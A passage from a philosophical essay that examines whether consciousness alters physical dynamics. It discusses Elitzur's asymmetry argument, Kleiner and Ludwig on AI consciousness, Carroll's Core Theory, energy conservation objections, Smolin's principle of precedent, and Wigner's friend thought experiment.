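Whether known physics can explain talk about experience matters to all sides. Elitzur himself says that if someone proved that physical laws alone would make an intelligent system claim to have qualia distinct from its perceptions, the mind-body problem would be settled in favour of physicalism. Chalmers later used the term "meta-problem of consciousness" for the task of explaining why we think and say that there is a hard problem. He classes it as one of the "easy" problems because it concerns behaviour, although nobody has solved it.

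He had sketched an answer in 1996, using the example of a machine that perceives its surroundings and can reflect on what it perceives. If asked how it knows that there is a red tricycle in front of it, an efficiently designed machine would reply that it just sees it, because it has no access to the details of its own processing. If it went on reflecting, it might wonder why red looks one way and blue another. Its engineers would know that the two colours merely put it into different internal states, but that would not answer the machine's question.

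Elitzur denies that this bafflement is the same as ours, and offers what he calls an Asymmetry Proof. Chalmers can conceive of a duplicate of himself that lacks qualia. Elitzur names this duplicate Charmless and supposes that it mistakes its direct perceptions for something extra. But physical law guarantees that any duplicate of Charmless will have those perceptions too, so Elitzur says that Charmless cannot conceive of a duplicate without them. Since Chalmers and Charmless differ in what they can conceive, Elitzur concludes that explaining Charmless's bafflement does not explain ours.

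I don't think the proof works. The laws may guarantee that Charmless has its perceptions, but they don't guarantee that Charmless knows this. If it wrongly takes its perceptions to be something non-physical, it should find it easy to imagine a duplicate that lacks them. Similarly, people who see a stick that looks bent in water can easily imagine it looking straight, although the laws of optics make it look bent.

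The proof has a fairer point behind it, about how to define a zombie. In 1994 the philosopher Todd Moody argued that zombies would not be puzzled by consciousness. Dennett replied that zombies behave exactly like us by definition, so they would be puzzled too. Elitzur thinks we should define a zombie only as something that works physically like a human and lacks qualia, and then let physics determine what it says. That is reasonable, but then nobody is entitled to assume the result. He also proposes a test, which is to build a machine with excellent sensors and ask it what red is. If it talks about wavelengths and then adds, unprompted, that it can never know whether other people's red is like its own, and nobody planted the remark, he would conclude that it has qualia. Today's language models could not meet that last condition, because their training text is full of people making the remark.

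If neuroscientists trace our puzzlement about consciousness to its physical causes, illusionists and Chalmers will still disagree about whether anything is left to explain, but nobody will need a non-physical cause to explain why we talk about experience. Elitzur's case for new physics depends on neuroscientists never finding those causes, and they have hardly begun to look.

### What would follow for computers

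Suppose that experience does change how matter moves. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, derive a consequence for AI. They call consciousness dynamically relevant if a conscious system changes over time in a different way from what a theory that leaves consciousness out would predict. They compare it to the load in a car. A heavy box in the boot changes the car's path round a car park, but the colour of the seats does not. Their argument, in outline, is:

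1. Engineers design and verify processors in a way that prevents or suppresses anything that would change the computation.
2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, then something does change that system's computation.
3. AI systems run on such processors.
4. So if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems are not conscious.

Before manufacture, engineers verify the design by simulating it to make sure that physical effects, such as electrons tunnelling through a transistor's insulating layer, will not spoil the computation. Afterwards they test the finished chips.

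One might object to premise 2 that consciousness could disturb the electrons in a chip without ever flipping a bit. Kleiner and Ludwig's formal proof covers this case, but it also assumes that whether an AI is conscious depends only on facts at the level of its computation and above. Since no bit flips, the same computation could also run on electrons that obey ordinary quantum theory exactly. By the assumption, if the AI with disturbed electrons is conscious, so is the AI with undisturbed ones, which contradicts dynamical relevance. Kleiner and Ludwig describe the condition behind this assumption as very weak. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on what a system is made of would disagree, and could say that a chip might be conscious in a way that never shows up in its output.

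They accept that verification is imperfect and that chips make errors, but they argue that the errors are probably mostly random, whereas one would expect the effects of consciousness to be systematic. On a chip with built-in randomness, consciousness might determine individual outcomes but could not change their probabilities, and they doubt that this would be enough. Their argument depends on a chip's design forcing it to follow rules that take no account of consciousness, and they do not claim that deterministic systems can't be conscious. The argument does not apply to brains, because nobody verifies neurons. It may not apply to quantum computers either, because any check on them would probably have to rely on the notion of measurement, and if consciousness collapses the wave function, it could still have an effect there.

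The argument then depends on whether consciousness is dynamically relevant. The preprint, Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, gave what it called a "very good, if not compelling" reason for assuming that it is, namely that experiments on consciousness rely on reports. A volunteer presses a button when she has consciously seen a flash, and if the press did not depend on her consciousness, the experimenter could learn nothing about her consciousness from it. The published version only calls the assumption plausible and states that the paper does not establish it.

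Both views that reject new dynamics can explain this without much trouble. An epiphenomenalist can say that one brain event causes both the experience and the press, as a drop in air pressure causes both a storm and a falling barometer, so the press is still good evidence of the experience. A physicalist like Carroll can say that the press does depend on consciousness, which is a higher-level description of what the brain is doing. Kleiner and Ludwig assume that theories at different levels agree with one another, so a difference at any level carries down to the most basic one, which for practical purposes is quantum theory. Their theorem therefore requires much more than a link between experience and the press. It requires consciousness to make particles depart from quantum predictions, and a volunteer pressing a button is no evidence that it does.

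Their result implies that if an AI on ordinary chips says that it is conscious, its consciousness cannot have caused the statement. If it had, consciousness would be dynamically relevant, and the AI would then not be conscious. If Charmless ran on ordinary chips and said it was baffled by red, without anyone having planted the idea, it would count as conscious by Elitzur's test. But his own view that qualia move matter, combined with this theorem, would imply that it was not conscious.

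## Does known physics leave room for mind to act on the brain?

If experience changes how matter moves, the known laws of physics must sometimes give wrong predictions inside a brain. Sean Carroll thinks this very unlikely, because brains consist of ordinary matter at ordinary energies, where physicists understand the laws best. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Carroll (2021) claims only that we know the basic laws for the particles and forces in everyday objects. He doesn't claim that physics is nearly finished or that particle physics helps much with psychology, and he lists dark matter among the things nobody understands.

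Those laws make up the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with gravity in its weak-field form. The physicist Frank Wilczek, who argued for the name in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), wrote that experimenters have tested the theory's equations under far more extreme conditions than chemistry or biology requires.

### A theory with a built-in limit

In a quantum field theory, particles are ripples in fields that fill all of space. An electron is a ripple in the electron field, and two electrons repel each other through the electromagnetic field. Physicists don't know how these fields behave at extremely high energies, or equivalently at extremely short distances. Fields may not even exist at those scales.

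They avoid this problem by using an effective field theory. They choose an energy Λ, called the cutoff, and describe only processes in which particles exchange less energy than Λ. Whatever happens above the cutoff affects those processes mainly through a few numbers, such as masses and charges, which experimenters can measure. Similarly, an engineer can use water's density and viscosity to calculate how it flows through a pipe, without knowing anything about molecules.

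Carroll shows why a few numbers are enough with a single simple field φ, whose potential energy is

V(φ) = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

The series never ends, but the later terms hardly matter at low energies. In a process with a typical energy E, the φ⁶ term is smaller than the φ⁴ term by a factor of roughly (E/Λ)² if the coefficients c are all near 1. If E is a billionth of Λ, that factor is 10⁻¹⁸. Carroll admits that the condition on the coefficients is expected but not proven, though it holds in models where physicists can calculate them.

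This gives the Core Theory an advantage over Newton's theory of gravity. Nothing in Newton's inverse-square law indicated where it would break down. It might have failed for very weak forces, for fast objects or for antimatter, and physicists had to find out by experiment that it fails when gravity is strong. An effective field theory comes with a statement of where it should work, so physicists can trust it in some situations they have never tested directly.

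The reasoning assumes that an effective field theory is the right kind of theory for low energies. Carroll relies on Steven Weinberg, who argued in *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?* that almost any deeper theory should look like a quantum field theory at low energies. The argument requires the deeper theory to obey quantum mechanics, agree with special relativity at those energies, and make the results of widely separated experiments independent of each other. Weinberg called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously.

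### From colliders to neurons

At the Large Hadron Collider, protons collide with a total energy of about 10¹³ electron volts (eV), but many smaller particles inside them share that energy. Carroll therefore takes 10¹¹ eV as the energy up to which physicists have thoroughly explored collisions between individual particles. Removing the electron from a hydrogen atom takes 13.6 eV, and breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 eV. The chemical reactions in living things all involve less than 10² eV. Physicists would have to be wrong about the tested range by a factor of a billion for a brain to lie outside it.

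The energy limit applies to the energy that particles exchange when they interact, not to an object's total energy, so a brain can stay within it despite containing about 10²⁷ particles. Even in a speeding bullet, a proton has a kinetic energy of only about 0.01 eV. Gravity also has to be weak, which in practice means staying away from black holes. According to *Quantum General Relativity and Effective Field Theory* (2022), gravity under these conditions behaves much like the other forces, and quantum corrections to it are small.

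Within the range where it applies, the Core Theory has an equation that predicts a system's later state from its complete quantum state. According to Carroll, if the system is Alice's brain, we can only accept the equation's prediction or change the theory.

### New particles and forces

The least radical change would be to add a field that physicists have missed. Suppose that brains contain an unknown particle, X, which acts on electrons by exchanging another particle, Y, with them. In quantum field theory, a rule called crossing symmetry links this process to one in which an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, collide and turn into a Y that decays into an X and an anti-X. So if X can affect the electrons in a brain, electron–positron collisions can produce it.

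Physicists at the Large Electron–Positron Collider looked for such particles indirectly. They measured how quickly a heavy particle called the Z boson decays, because it decays sooner if it has more kinds of particle to decay into. They expressed the result as a number of neutrino types and got 2.9840 ± 0.0082. Three types are known, so the result rules out another particle that is lighter than half the Z's mass and interacts at least as strongly as a neutrino. Neutrinos themselves interact too rarely to influence the brain, since only about one of all those that pass through a person in a lifetime interacts with an atom in the body.

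X could instead be too heavy for colliders to produce, but then astronomers' estimates of dark matter limit how common it can be. At a mass of 10¹¹ eV, there could be about three X particles in a litre, or about four in a whole brain.

A new force could also come from a field whose particles are too hard to detect individually, as gravity does. Experimenters have looked for one by measuring the forces between objects made of different materials. At distances above a tenth of a millimetre, any new force must be weaker than gravity. At a thousandth of a millimetre, which is smaller than most cells, it could be a billion times stronger than gravity. Even then, it would have only 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism, and the leftover electrical forces between molecules would be much stronger.

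### Particles that respond to minds

Perhaps the fields are the familiar ones, but their properties depend on what someone is experiencing. Carroll writes this as m → m(S) and q → q(S), where m is a particle's mass, q its charge, and S a situation that includes mental facts. If the electron's charge changed slightly while a person was in pain, chemical reactions in the neurons would speed up or slow down, and the person might say "ouch" when they otherwise wouldn't have. A theorist would have to specify S and give laws for how it changes. Energy would also no longer be conserved unless something else made up the difference.

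Panpsychists might instead propose that each electron has its own mental state. If that state could vary independently of the electron's physical properties, particle physicists would already have noticed. To calculate how often a collision produces an electron, they add up the contributions from every state the electron could be in, and the data fit two spin states. If there were also "happy" and "sad" electrons, as Carroll puts it, there would be four states. In the simplest case, collisions that create an electron and a positron would happen twice as often as they do.

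This rules out varying moods, but not a single mood that all electrons share, which would not change the calculation. Philip Goff accepts something close to this in *Putting Consciousness First*, his reply to Carroll and other critics. He says that charge is itself a form of consciousness, and that a very simple mind could have an experience that never changes. His view is consistent with the scattering data because it predicts the same scattering as known physics.

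### What colliders can't rule out

Carroll allows that two other changes are compatible with existing data. One is to add a mental term to the Born rule. In Carroll's version, the probability of an outcome a is

p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ)

where ψₐ is the outcome's amplitude and Mₐ is some mental aspect of the situation. Suppose that a neuron's firing depends on a quantum event with an amplitude of 0.6. The ordinary rule gives a probability of 0.36, but the new rule might give 0.38 if firing would relieve pain. Kent's cartoon law is similar, except that it puts weights on whole histories of the universe. Experimenters have tested the Born rule with equipment that presumably isn't conscious, so M would have been absent and the ordinary rule would have held.

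A mind that only picked individual outcomes, without changing how often each occurs, would not require a new physical rule. Gambini (2025), in *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe*, argues that consciousness can exert a causal influence because quantum mechanics leaves outcomes open. But as long as the ordinary quantum probabilities hold exactly, pain can't make a person more likely to say "ouch" than physicists would calculate.

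The other possibility is strong emergence, in which a complex system behaves in ways that nobody could predict even from complete knowledge of its parts and their laws. New laws might take effect only when matter reaches a certain degree of organization. As an example, Carroll suggests that particle masses might depend on integrated information theory's measure of consciousness, which is roughly how unified a system's causal structure is. Particle physicists usually collide a few particles at a time, so their experiments would never have reached the required degree of organization.

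Carroll's more serious reason for doubting such laws is that they would violate locality. In the Core Theory, a field at one point responds only to the fields at that point and to how they vary there. An electron therefore moves according to the same equation in a rock as in a brain. To obey a special law in a brain, it would have to respond to how billions of distant neurons are arranged. Bacteria do something similar when they switch genes on or off according to how crowded their colony is, but they rely on internal machinery that registers their surroundings, and an electron, as far as anyone knows, has no internal parts.

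His other reason is that the brain is not an extreme environment for particles, since it is nearly empty by the standards of particle physics. He divides it into cubes with sides of one electron Compton wavelength, a standard length in the field of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres. A brain of 1,260 cubic centimetres contains about 10³² such cubes but only 10²⁷ particles, so there are fewer than 10⁻⁵ particles per cube.

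That calculation would be much stronger evidence against a law triggered by density than against one triggered by organization, since a brain and a bowl of soup can have the same density. The case against strong emergence therefore depends mostly on locality.

### Would the energy add up?

Philosophers have objected since Leibniz that a non-physical mind could not move the body without breaking conservation laws. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, set out an improved version of the argument:

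1. If non-physical minds influenced brains, energy would not be conserved in brains.
2. Energy is conserved in brains, as a matter of physical necessity.
3. So non-physical minds do not influence brains.

"Conserved" here means that any change in the energy inside a region matches the flow across the region's boundary. The energy in a brain doesn't have to stay constant, because the brain takes in fuel from the blood and gives off heat.

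Many dualists have tried to escape by denying the first premise. The philosopher E. J. Lowe, for example, suggested in 1992 that the mind might act by slightly changing constants such as the electron's charge, without creating or destroying energy. Cucu and Pitts test this on a simple field φ with a variable constant k, and find that the energy accounts fail to balance by

½φ² × (the rate at which k changes)

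For example, a spring of stiffness k stretched by a distance x stores ½kx² of energy. At a stretch of 10 centimetres, raising the stiffness from 100 to 101 newtons per metre adds 0.005 joules, even though the spring hasn't moved. If a mind raised the stiffness, that added energy would have no source.

In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that energy is conserved if the laws of physics are the same at all times, and that momentum is conserved if they are the same in all places. The converse also holds for theories of the usual mathematical form. A mind that acts on one brain during one lifetime makes the laws differ between times and places, so by the converse neither quantity is conserved where it acts. Cucu and Pitts also see little hope in saying that the mind has its own energy to exchange, and ask what rate of change of a belief would balance one gram moving at two metres per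 second.

So Cucu and Pitts accept the first premise and reject the second. In their view, energy is conserved except where minds act. If Susie's soul starts the nerve signals that raise her arm, energy is not conserved in her brain at that moment, and they ask, "So what?" Engineers could still rely on conservation in refrigerators, where presumably no mind acts. Assuming conservation in the brain means assuming that no mind acts there, which is the point in dispute. Cucu and Pitts conclude that a decent objection has to come from studying brains.

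Their calculations use classical physics and leave aside the quantum case, which they think would, if anything, be easier for the dualist. Within those limits, their reply seems right. Conservation follows from the laws being uniform, so it can't independently show that they are. But the reply doesn't make non-conservation likely. Cucu and Pitts say themselves that, without arguments for interaction, exempting the brain from conservation laws would be as unreasonable as exempting Venus. How much weight to give an exception for the brain therefore depends on arguments like those from evolution and from talk about experience.

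### Has anyone checked a brain?

Carroll's confidence that the Core Theory holds in the brain comes from extrapolation. Nobody has tested the theory by predicting what a brain will do. Its equation applies to a brain in principle, but no computer could solve it for 10²⁷ particles, and no one could measure the starting state.

Goff once accepted the argument that if the brain had irreducible powers, someone would probably have found them by now. Conversations with neuroscientists changed his mind, and he now thinks they know too little about the brain to support it. They understand the basic chemistry of neurons and know a fair amount about what large brain regions do, but they don't know how the cells produce those functions. One pixel of a typical brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons and 220 kilometres of the fibres that carry their signals. A small departure from the Core Theory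 could easily go unnoticed at that resolution.

Goff also denies that strong emergence would modify the Core Theory. He thinks the theory correctly describes what particles contribute, and the brain as a whole contributes something more. Similarly, nobody concludes that the law of gravity has failed when a magnet lifts a nail. But Goff grants that a superintelligence relying only on the Core Theory would mispredict where some of the particles in his brain would go. Carroll claims that the Core Theory already includes everything that moves those particles. If the brain as a whole also moves them, that claim is false, whether one calls the extra influence a modification or an addition.

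Carroll acknowledges that the extrapolation also assumes locality. He imagines a force that a collection of particles produces when it forms a brain but not when it forms a cantaloupe. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this possibility carefully, and he sees little motivation to.

Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, questions a related assumption, that what happens at small scales fixes everything that happens at large ones. Physicists use renormalization to calculate how a theory's masses and interaction strengths vary with scale. Adlam argues that, except at certain special points, they can run this calculation in either direction, so the mathematics doesn't require them to treat small scales as more basic. She does not claim to have shown that large-scale behavior ever fails to depend on small-scale behavior, and her argument is not about minds.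 It makes strong emergence slightly less implausible but gives no reason to expect it in brains.

### Events without precedent

In *Physics, time and qualia*, the physicist Lee Smolin and his colleagues Cortes and Verde agree with Carroll that experience can have no effects under the present laws, and they thank him for a remark that changed their minds on the issue. But they also think, much as Kent does, that consciousness must have helped animals survive. They conclude that physicists should give up the idea that a few equations govern everything.

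In their theory, the world consists of events in which something indefinite becomes definite. They divide physics into Mode I, which is unitary evolution, and Mode II, which covers everything else in quantum theory, including how definite results come about and how likely each is. They look for consciousness in Mode II because, they say, experience is always definite.

That would still leave far too many conscious events, so Cortes and colleagues add a restriction based on Smolin's principle of precedent, which says that what we call laws are more like habits. An atom in a familiar situation behaves as atoms in that situation have behaved before, with the same probabilities. In a situation that has never occurred before, no law determines even the probabilities. They propose that experience accompanies these unprecedented events. Smolin had stated the restriction in terms of an event's "view",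 roughly the information it receives from its causal past. Only a view that doesn't duplicate an earlier one in that past can accompany experience.

This would give experience room to act, but the theory needs an exact rule for when two situations count as the same. If every detail counts, almost everything is unprecedented, and it is hard to see why physics is so regular. If only a few details count, the chemistry of a neuron may be as routine as that of a liver cell. Physicists can also prepare quantum states of many particles that have probably never existed before. If those states behaved lawfully from the start, that would count against the principle. If they didn't, the theory's defenders would have to explain why the laboratory equipment isn't conscious. Goff likes the proposal but wants its empirical implications worked out, such as whether unprecedented events are more common in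 the front of the brain than in the back.

Even if Smolin's theory succeeded, it would not explain experience. *Condensed Past, Thick Present* (2026), which builds on the theory, notes that Smolin himself admits he doesn't claim it resolves the dualism of matter and consciousness.

### The price of changed dynamics

Carroll says that he assumes the world is entirely physical, and that "all bets are off" otherwise, so his argument does not prove physicalism. A dualist who already believes that minds move matter can reject his conclusion without making a mistake in physics. But the dualist then has to say which part of a very successful theory fails in brains, and produce an equation to replace it. Neither Kent's cartoon nor Smolin's principle is yet a theory that does this.

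The argument also doesn't help answer Chalmers's question. Suppose someone solved the equation for every particle in Alice's brain and correctly predicted her kiss and her conference talks. Physicalists, Russellian monists and people who favour psychophysical laws would all have expected the same movements, so the success of the Core Theory wouldn't show which of them is right.

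## What did Wigner conclude from his friend?

Eugene Wigner concluded that consciousness changes how matter behaves, and that the equations of quantum theory therefore fail for conscious beings. He started with a gap in physics, the measurement problem, and thought that the mind filled it, whereas those who argue from what people say about experience start with the mind and look for such a gap.

Wigner made the argument in a 1961 essay, "Remarks on the Mind-Body Question". The statistician I. J. Good (1962) published it in *The Scientist Speculates* among more than a hundred "partly-baked ideas", including ones on remote-control dentistry and clairvoyance in rats. But Wigner was a serious physicist who had helped build the mathematics of quantum theory, and he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1963.

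Wigner defended two claims. The first, which most physicalists would accept, was that consciousness arises wherever certain physical and chemical conditions hold. The second was that consciousness acts back on those conditions, so that a human body departs from the laws for inanimate matter. He supported the second claim with the story of the friend and with a more general argument about cause and effect. The essay is famous for the story, but Wigner considered that story the "less cogent" of the two arguments.

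### Where does the observer begin?

The idea grew out of the work of John von Neumann, who had gone to the same school in Budapest as Wigner. In 1932 von Neumann treated the measuring device as a quantum system, which leaves the object and the device in a joint superposition. He then asked what happens if something observes the device. Suppose the device registers whether there has been a flash, an eye looks at the device, and a brain receives the signal. The state becomes

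α|flash⟩|device 1⟩|eye 1⟩|brain 1⟩ + β|no flash⟩|device 2⟩|eye 2⟩|brain 2⟩

Each new link joins the superposition, and none of them removes a term. To get a result, von Neumann had to apply the collapse rule somewhere along the chain. He proved that the choice of where to apply it doesn't affect the probabilities. The probability of a flash is |α|² whether the boundary between observed and observer lies at the device or deep inside the observer's head.

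Many later writers credit von Neumann with the view that consciousness ends the chain. Primas and Esfeld (1997), in *A Critical Review of Wigner's Work on the Conceptual Foundations*, find him "not very explicit" on the point. French (2020), in *From a Lost History to a New Future*, denies that von Neumann gave consciousness this role.

Von Neumann's proof covers what the last observer finds on reading the chain, but not an experiment that tests for interference between the two terms, because the result of that experiment depends on whether a collapse has already happened.

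In 1939 Fritz London and Edmond Bauer published a pamphlet on the same problem. They wrote that an observer, unlike a device, has a "faculty of introspection" through which he knows his own state directly. In their view, this entitles him to "cut the chain of statistical correlations" and assign the object a definite state. Primas and Esfeld take this to mean that human consciousness selects one term of the superposition.

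French disagrees. London had studied phenomenology, the philosophy of experience founded by Edmund Husserl, before he became a physicist. On French's reading, the observer's consciousness does nothing to the wave function. By reflecting on what he has seen, the observer separates himself from the object, and only then is there a distinct subject and an object with a definite state. French can cite London and Bauer's remark that the new wave function does not come from "a mysterious interaction". The philosopher Abner Shimony, who had criticised the pamphlet in the 1960s as a theory of mind-caused collapse, later accepted a phenomenological reading. Otávio Bueno still rejects it.

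If French is right, London and Bauer were not proposing new physics. But Wigner read the pamphlet as a summary of the orthodox view, and he cited the remark about introspection at the crucial step of his own argument.

### The friend and the flash

Wigner imagined an object with two states. In state ψ₁ an observer who looks at it sees a flash, and in state ψ₂ he doesn't. A friend looks. Afterwards the friend is either in state χ₁, in which he would answer "yes" if someone asked whether he saw a flash, or in state χ₂, in which he would answer "no". So ψ₁ leads to ψ₁×χ₁ and ψ₂ leads to ψ₂×χ₂, where the cross joins the states of object and friend. If the object starts in the superposition αψ₁ + βψ₂, linearity gives

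α(ψ₁×χ₁) + β(ψ₂×χ₂)

This is the entangled measuring device again, with a person in its place.

Wigner then asks the friend whether he saw a flash. The friend says yes with probability |α|² and no with probability |β|², and from then on the object behaves consistently with the answer. Wigner saw no problem with this as long as he kept his "privileged position as ultimate observer".

Wigner's difficulty arises when he then asks his friend, "What did you feel about the flash before I asked you?" The friend will reply that he has already told him he did (or didn't) see it. So the friend knew before anybody asked, and Wigner reasoned that the state before the question was therefore already either ψ₁×χ₁ or ψ₂×χ₂. The superposition would imply that the friend "was in a state of suspended animation" until Wigner spoke to him.

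Wigner accepted the superposition when an atom took the friend's place, because experimenters can observe its effects, but he found it absurd for a person. One could avoid the contradiction by calling it meaningless to ask what the friend's consciousness contained. But he thought this came close to solipsism, the view that only one's own mind is sure to exist, and that "few people, in their hearts, will go along with it". So he gave up linearity. He proposed that the friend's observation leaves object and friend in ψ₁×χ₁ with probability |α|² and in ψ₂×χ₂ with probability |β|², as Wigner's own observation would.

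### One hundred per cent or fifty

This is a disagreement about what would happen in an experiment. Let α and β both be 1/√2, and seal the friend and the object in a laboratory. Asking the friend what he saw is no help, because he says yes half the time whether or not the state has collapsed. An outside observer with complete control over the laboratory could instead test which of these two joint states it is in:

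S₊ = (1/√2)(ψ₁×χ₁ + ψ₂×χ₂)

S₋ = (1/√2)(ψ₁×χ₁ − ψ₂×χ₂)

If the laboratory has evolved unitarily, it is in S₊, and the test gives S₊ every time. If the friend's observation caused a collapse, the laboratory is in ψ₁×χ₁ or ψ₂×χ₂. Either state has an amplitude of 1/√2 for S₊, so the test gives S₊ half the time. The same arithmetic distinguishes electrons whose spins all point right from a batch in which half are up and half are down. Ten runs would be enough to tell collapse from unitary evolution, because a collapsed laboratory would give S₊ ten times in a row with a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

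Wigner also allowed for cases in between. He described the final state with an angle δ, which is 0° for orthodox quantum mechanics and 90° for a complete collapse. With equal amplitudes, the probability of S₊ works out as

½(1 + cos δ)

At 60°, for example, the test would succeed three times in four.

Quantum Frontiers' *I know I am but what are you?* argues that Wigner took the two states to differ in their physical properties. It defends him against Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner, who devised a more elaborate version of the story. They are among the physicists who have tried to dissolve the puzzle by saying that Wigner and his friend simply know different things. The test's predicted results support Wigner, because if the laboratory were really in ψ₁×χ₁ or ψ₂×χ₂ and he merely didn't know which, the test wouldn't succeed every time.

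Nobody can do the experiment with a person. Wigner cited David Bohm's 1951 textbook, where Bohm noted that the difference may be impossible to detect in practice for a complicated enough system. Decoherence explains why. If a single photon leaves the laboratory carrying a clear trace of what the friend saw, the test will succeed only half the time, even though nothing has collapsed.

If the test succeeded every time, Wigner's proposal would be wrong. If it succeeded half the time, experimenters would have to rule out leaks and show that an equally complicated device without consciousness passes the test before they could attribute the result to consciousness.

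### Does the conclusion follow?

The friend's reply that he knew before Wigner asked is no evidence of a collapse, because he would say so with or without one. If nothing collapses, the friend says in the term ψ₁×χ₁ that he saw a flash and knew it all along, and in the term ψ₂×χ₂ that he saw nothing and knew it all along. By linearity, each term evolves as it would on its own, so whichever answer Wigner hears, the friend is certain to add that he already knew.

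What Wigner needs is the assumption behind the reply, that there was a single fact about what the friend saw. *I know I am but what are you?* sets out his premises more explicitly than he did:

1. Isolated physical systems evolve unitarily.
2. Every consciousness has a definite experience at all times.
3. A consciousness has a definite experience exactly when its brain is in the corresponding state, and not when the brain is entangled with something else.

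These can't all be true of the friend. As Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A "thoughtful" Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, remark, Wigner's argument lacked the rigour of a theorem like Bell's, and it took later physicists to supply theorems based on his scenario. But the conflict is real. If the quantum state is a complete description of the laboratory, then either the state collapses by the time the friend has seen the result, or the friend has no single result that is a fact for everyone. (The pilot-wave theory avoids this choice, because its particle positions settle what the friend saw.)

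So far, consciousness enters the argument only as the reason for thinking that the friend's result is definite. The argument implies that collapse must happen no later than the friend's experience, but it doesn't identify the cause. If the states of large objects collapsed by themselves, collapse would already have happened in the apparatus or in the friend's retina, and his experience would be just as definite.

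Good, who edited the essay, noticed something similar. In a comment printed after it, he replaced the friend with a half-transparent photographic plate. A photocell behind the plate triggers a camera, which takes a picture of a clock. Anyone who later looks at the picture can tell whether the plate registered a flash, and when. The picture is as good a record as the friend's memory of what happened before anybody asked, although a photograph presumably has no conscious experience.

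Wigner argued by elimination from the latest time the collapse could have happened to its cause. He assumed that quantum mechanics holds for all inanimate objects, however large, so nothing before the friend's consciousness could cause the collapse. He knew that the physicist Günther Ludwig thought the theory fails for macroscopic systems. Wigner replied that there is no sharp line between small and large, since the human eye can detect as few as three quanta of light. This is a fair objection, but a line between conscious and unconscious systems is no easier to draw. Wigner himself thought there were enormous gradations of consciousness and that even plants might have a little of it.

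His view also has strange consequences for the past. Primas and Esfeld object that scientists date prehistoric events by radioactive decays that happened long before anybody measured them. Wigner could answer that a sample in a superposition of different decay histories would give the first scientist to examine it the same readings as one with a definite history. That is consistent, but it means the sample had no definite history until someone with a mind examined it.

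Even if Wigner was right that consciousness causes collapse, experience would not play the role that the argument from talk requires, because the collapse would not change the probabilities |α|² and |β|².

### What acts on matter and is acted on

Wigner preferred his other argument, which hardly uses quantum mechanics. Matter affects consciousness, as when alcohol changes a person's mental state. He wrote that physicists know of no case in which one thing influences another without being influenced in return, and he inferred that consciousness should affect matter too.

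Wigner compared the effect of consciousness on matter with the pressure of light. Matter obviously affects light, because otherwise we could not see it. Light also pushes on matter, but so weakly that physicists would probably have missed it if theory had not predicted it. Wigner thought the effect of consciousness might likewise be too small to notice under ordinary conditions.

The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because physicists could calculate how hard light should push, whereas Wigner had no equations for the effect of consciousness. He granted that his claims were more like proofs that a solution exists than methods for finding it, and that earlier attempts to detect the effect had all been crude and had failed. Good added a footnote challenging readers to build a "psycho-electric cell".

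The principle itself is doubtful too. In pilot-wave theory, the wave function guides the particles, but the particles do not affect the wave function. The theory may be false, but it is not absurd, so one-way influence is at least possible. The argument also assumes that consciousness is separate from the brain, which physicalists deny.

Wigner was a dualist for reasons unrelated to physics. His main objection to materialism was that people know the external world only through the contents of their own consciousness, so they could logically deny that the world exists but not that consciousness does. He also regarded a wave function as a summary of an observer's past impressions that is useful for predicting later ones. Someone who holds these views will naturally think that an impression entering a mind changes the wave function. Primas and Esfeld point out that many philosophers now believe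 people perceive physical things directly, rather than only through the contents of their consciousness.

### Everett's notebook

Hugh Everett had told almost the same story five years earlier, in a long draft of his doctoral thesis at Princeton, where Wigner was a professor. The draft was first published in Everett, Wheeler and colleagues (1973), *The Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*. In what Everett called an "amusing, but extremely hypothetical drama", observer A makes a measurement in a sealed room in space and writes the result in a notebook. Outside, observer B calculates what the quantum state of the whole room will be in a week and finds that it contains several different notebook entries.

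When the week is up, B opens the door and reads the notebook. He tells A that the result came about only at that moment, and that A's objective existence depended on B looking. A objects that, by the same reasoning, B's own existence may depend on another observer who has yet to open a door.

Everett considered several solutions. One was that a solipsist could hold that he alone causes collapse, but he should then feel uneasy writing quantum mechanics textbooks for readers to whom the collapse rule doesn't apply. Another was that the theory fails for living observers, as Wigner would soon argue. Everett thought that this violated von Neumann's own principle of "psycho-physical parallelism", which requires that an act of perception can be described as if it were a physical process. He wanted to be able to imagine a machine that obeys ordinary laws and that people would still call an observer.

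So he kept the Schrödinger equation and dropped collapse. An observer in his theory can be an automatic device with a memory. After the measurement, each term of the superposition contains an observer with one result recorded in both memory and notebook. In Wigner's notation, the friend in χ₁ remembers a flash, the friend in χ₂ remembers none, and neither is in suspended animation.

Everett's theory removes the absurdity that troubled Wigner by dropping his assumption that the friend saw only one thing. Wigner was unwilling to drop it, and in later papers he dismissed the idea of a quantum state of the universe as meaningless. The two men would have predicted different results for the sealed laboratory. Everett's theory implies that the test for S₊ succeeds every time.

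### Wigner changes his mind

Wigner gave up his conclusion in stages. In 1970 the German physicist H. Dieter Zeh published the first paper on what physicists later called decoherence. Zeh (2014) recalls in *John Bell's Varying Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* that Wigner helped him publish it and suggested inviting him to a conference at Varenna that year. Zeh argued that a macroscopic body is never isolated from its surroundings.

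This undermined the assumption that Wigner's elimination depended on. If quantum mechanics describes isolated systems, and no large object is isolated, then the theory may already fail for the apparatus. Primas and Esfeld find Wigner's first doubts on this point in notes from 1978. By 1983 he had concluded that quantum mechanics does not apply to the detailed behaviour of macroscopic bodies, a position close to the view of Ludwig's that he had resisted in 1961. He had also come to think that a theory should describe the observations of other people, and even of animals, without treating his own observations as the basic concept. Ballentine (2019), in *A Meeting with Wigner*, reports that at a conference in 1987 Wigner publicly distanced himself from the idea that consciousness plays a direct part in measurement.

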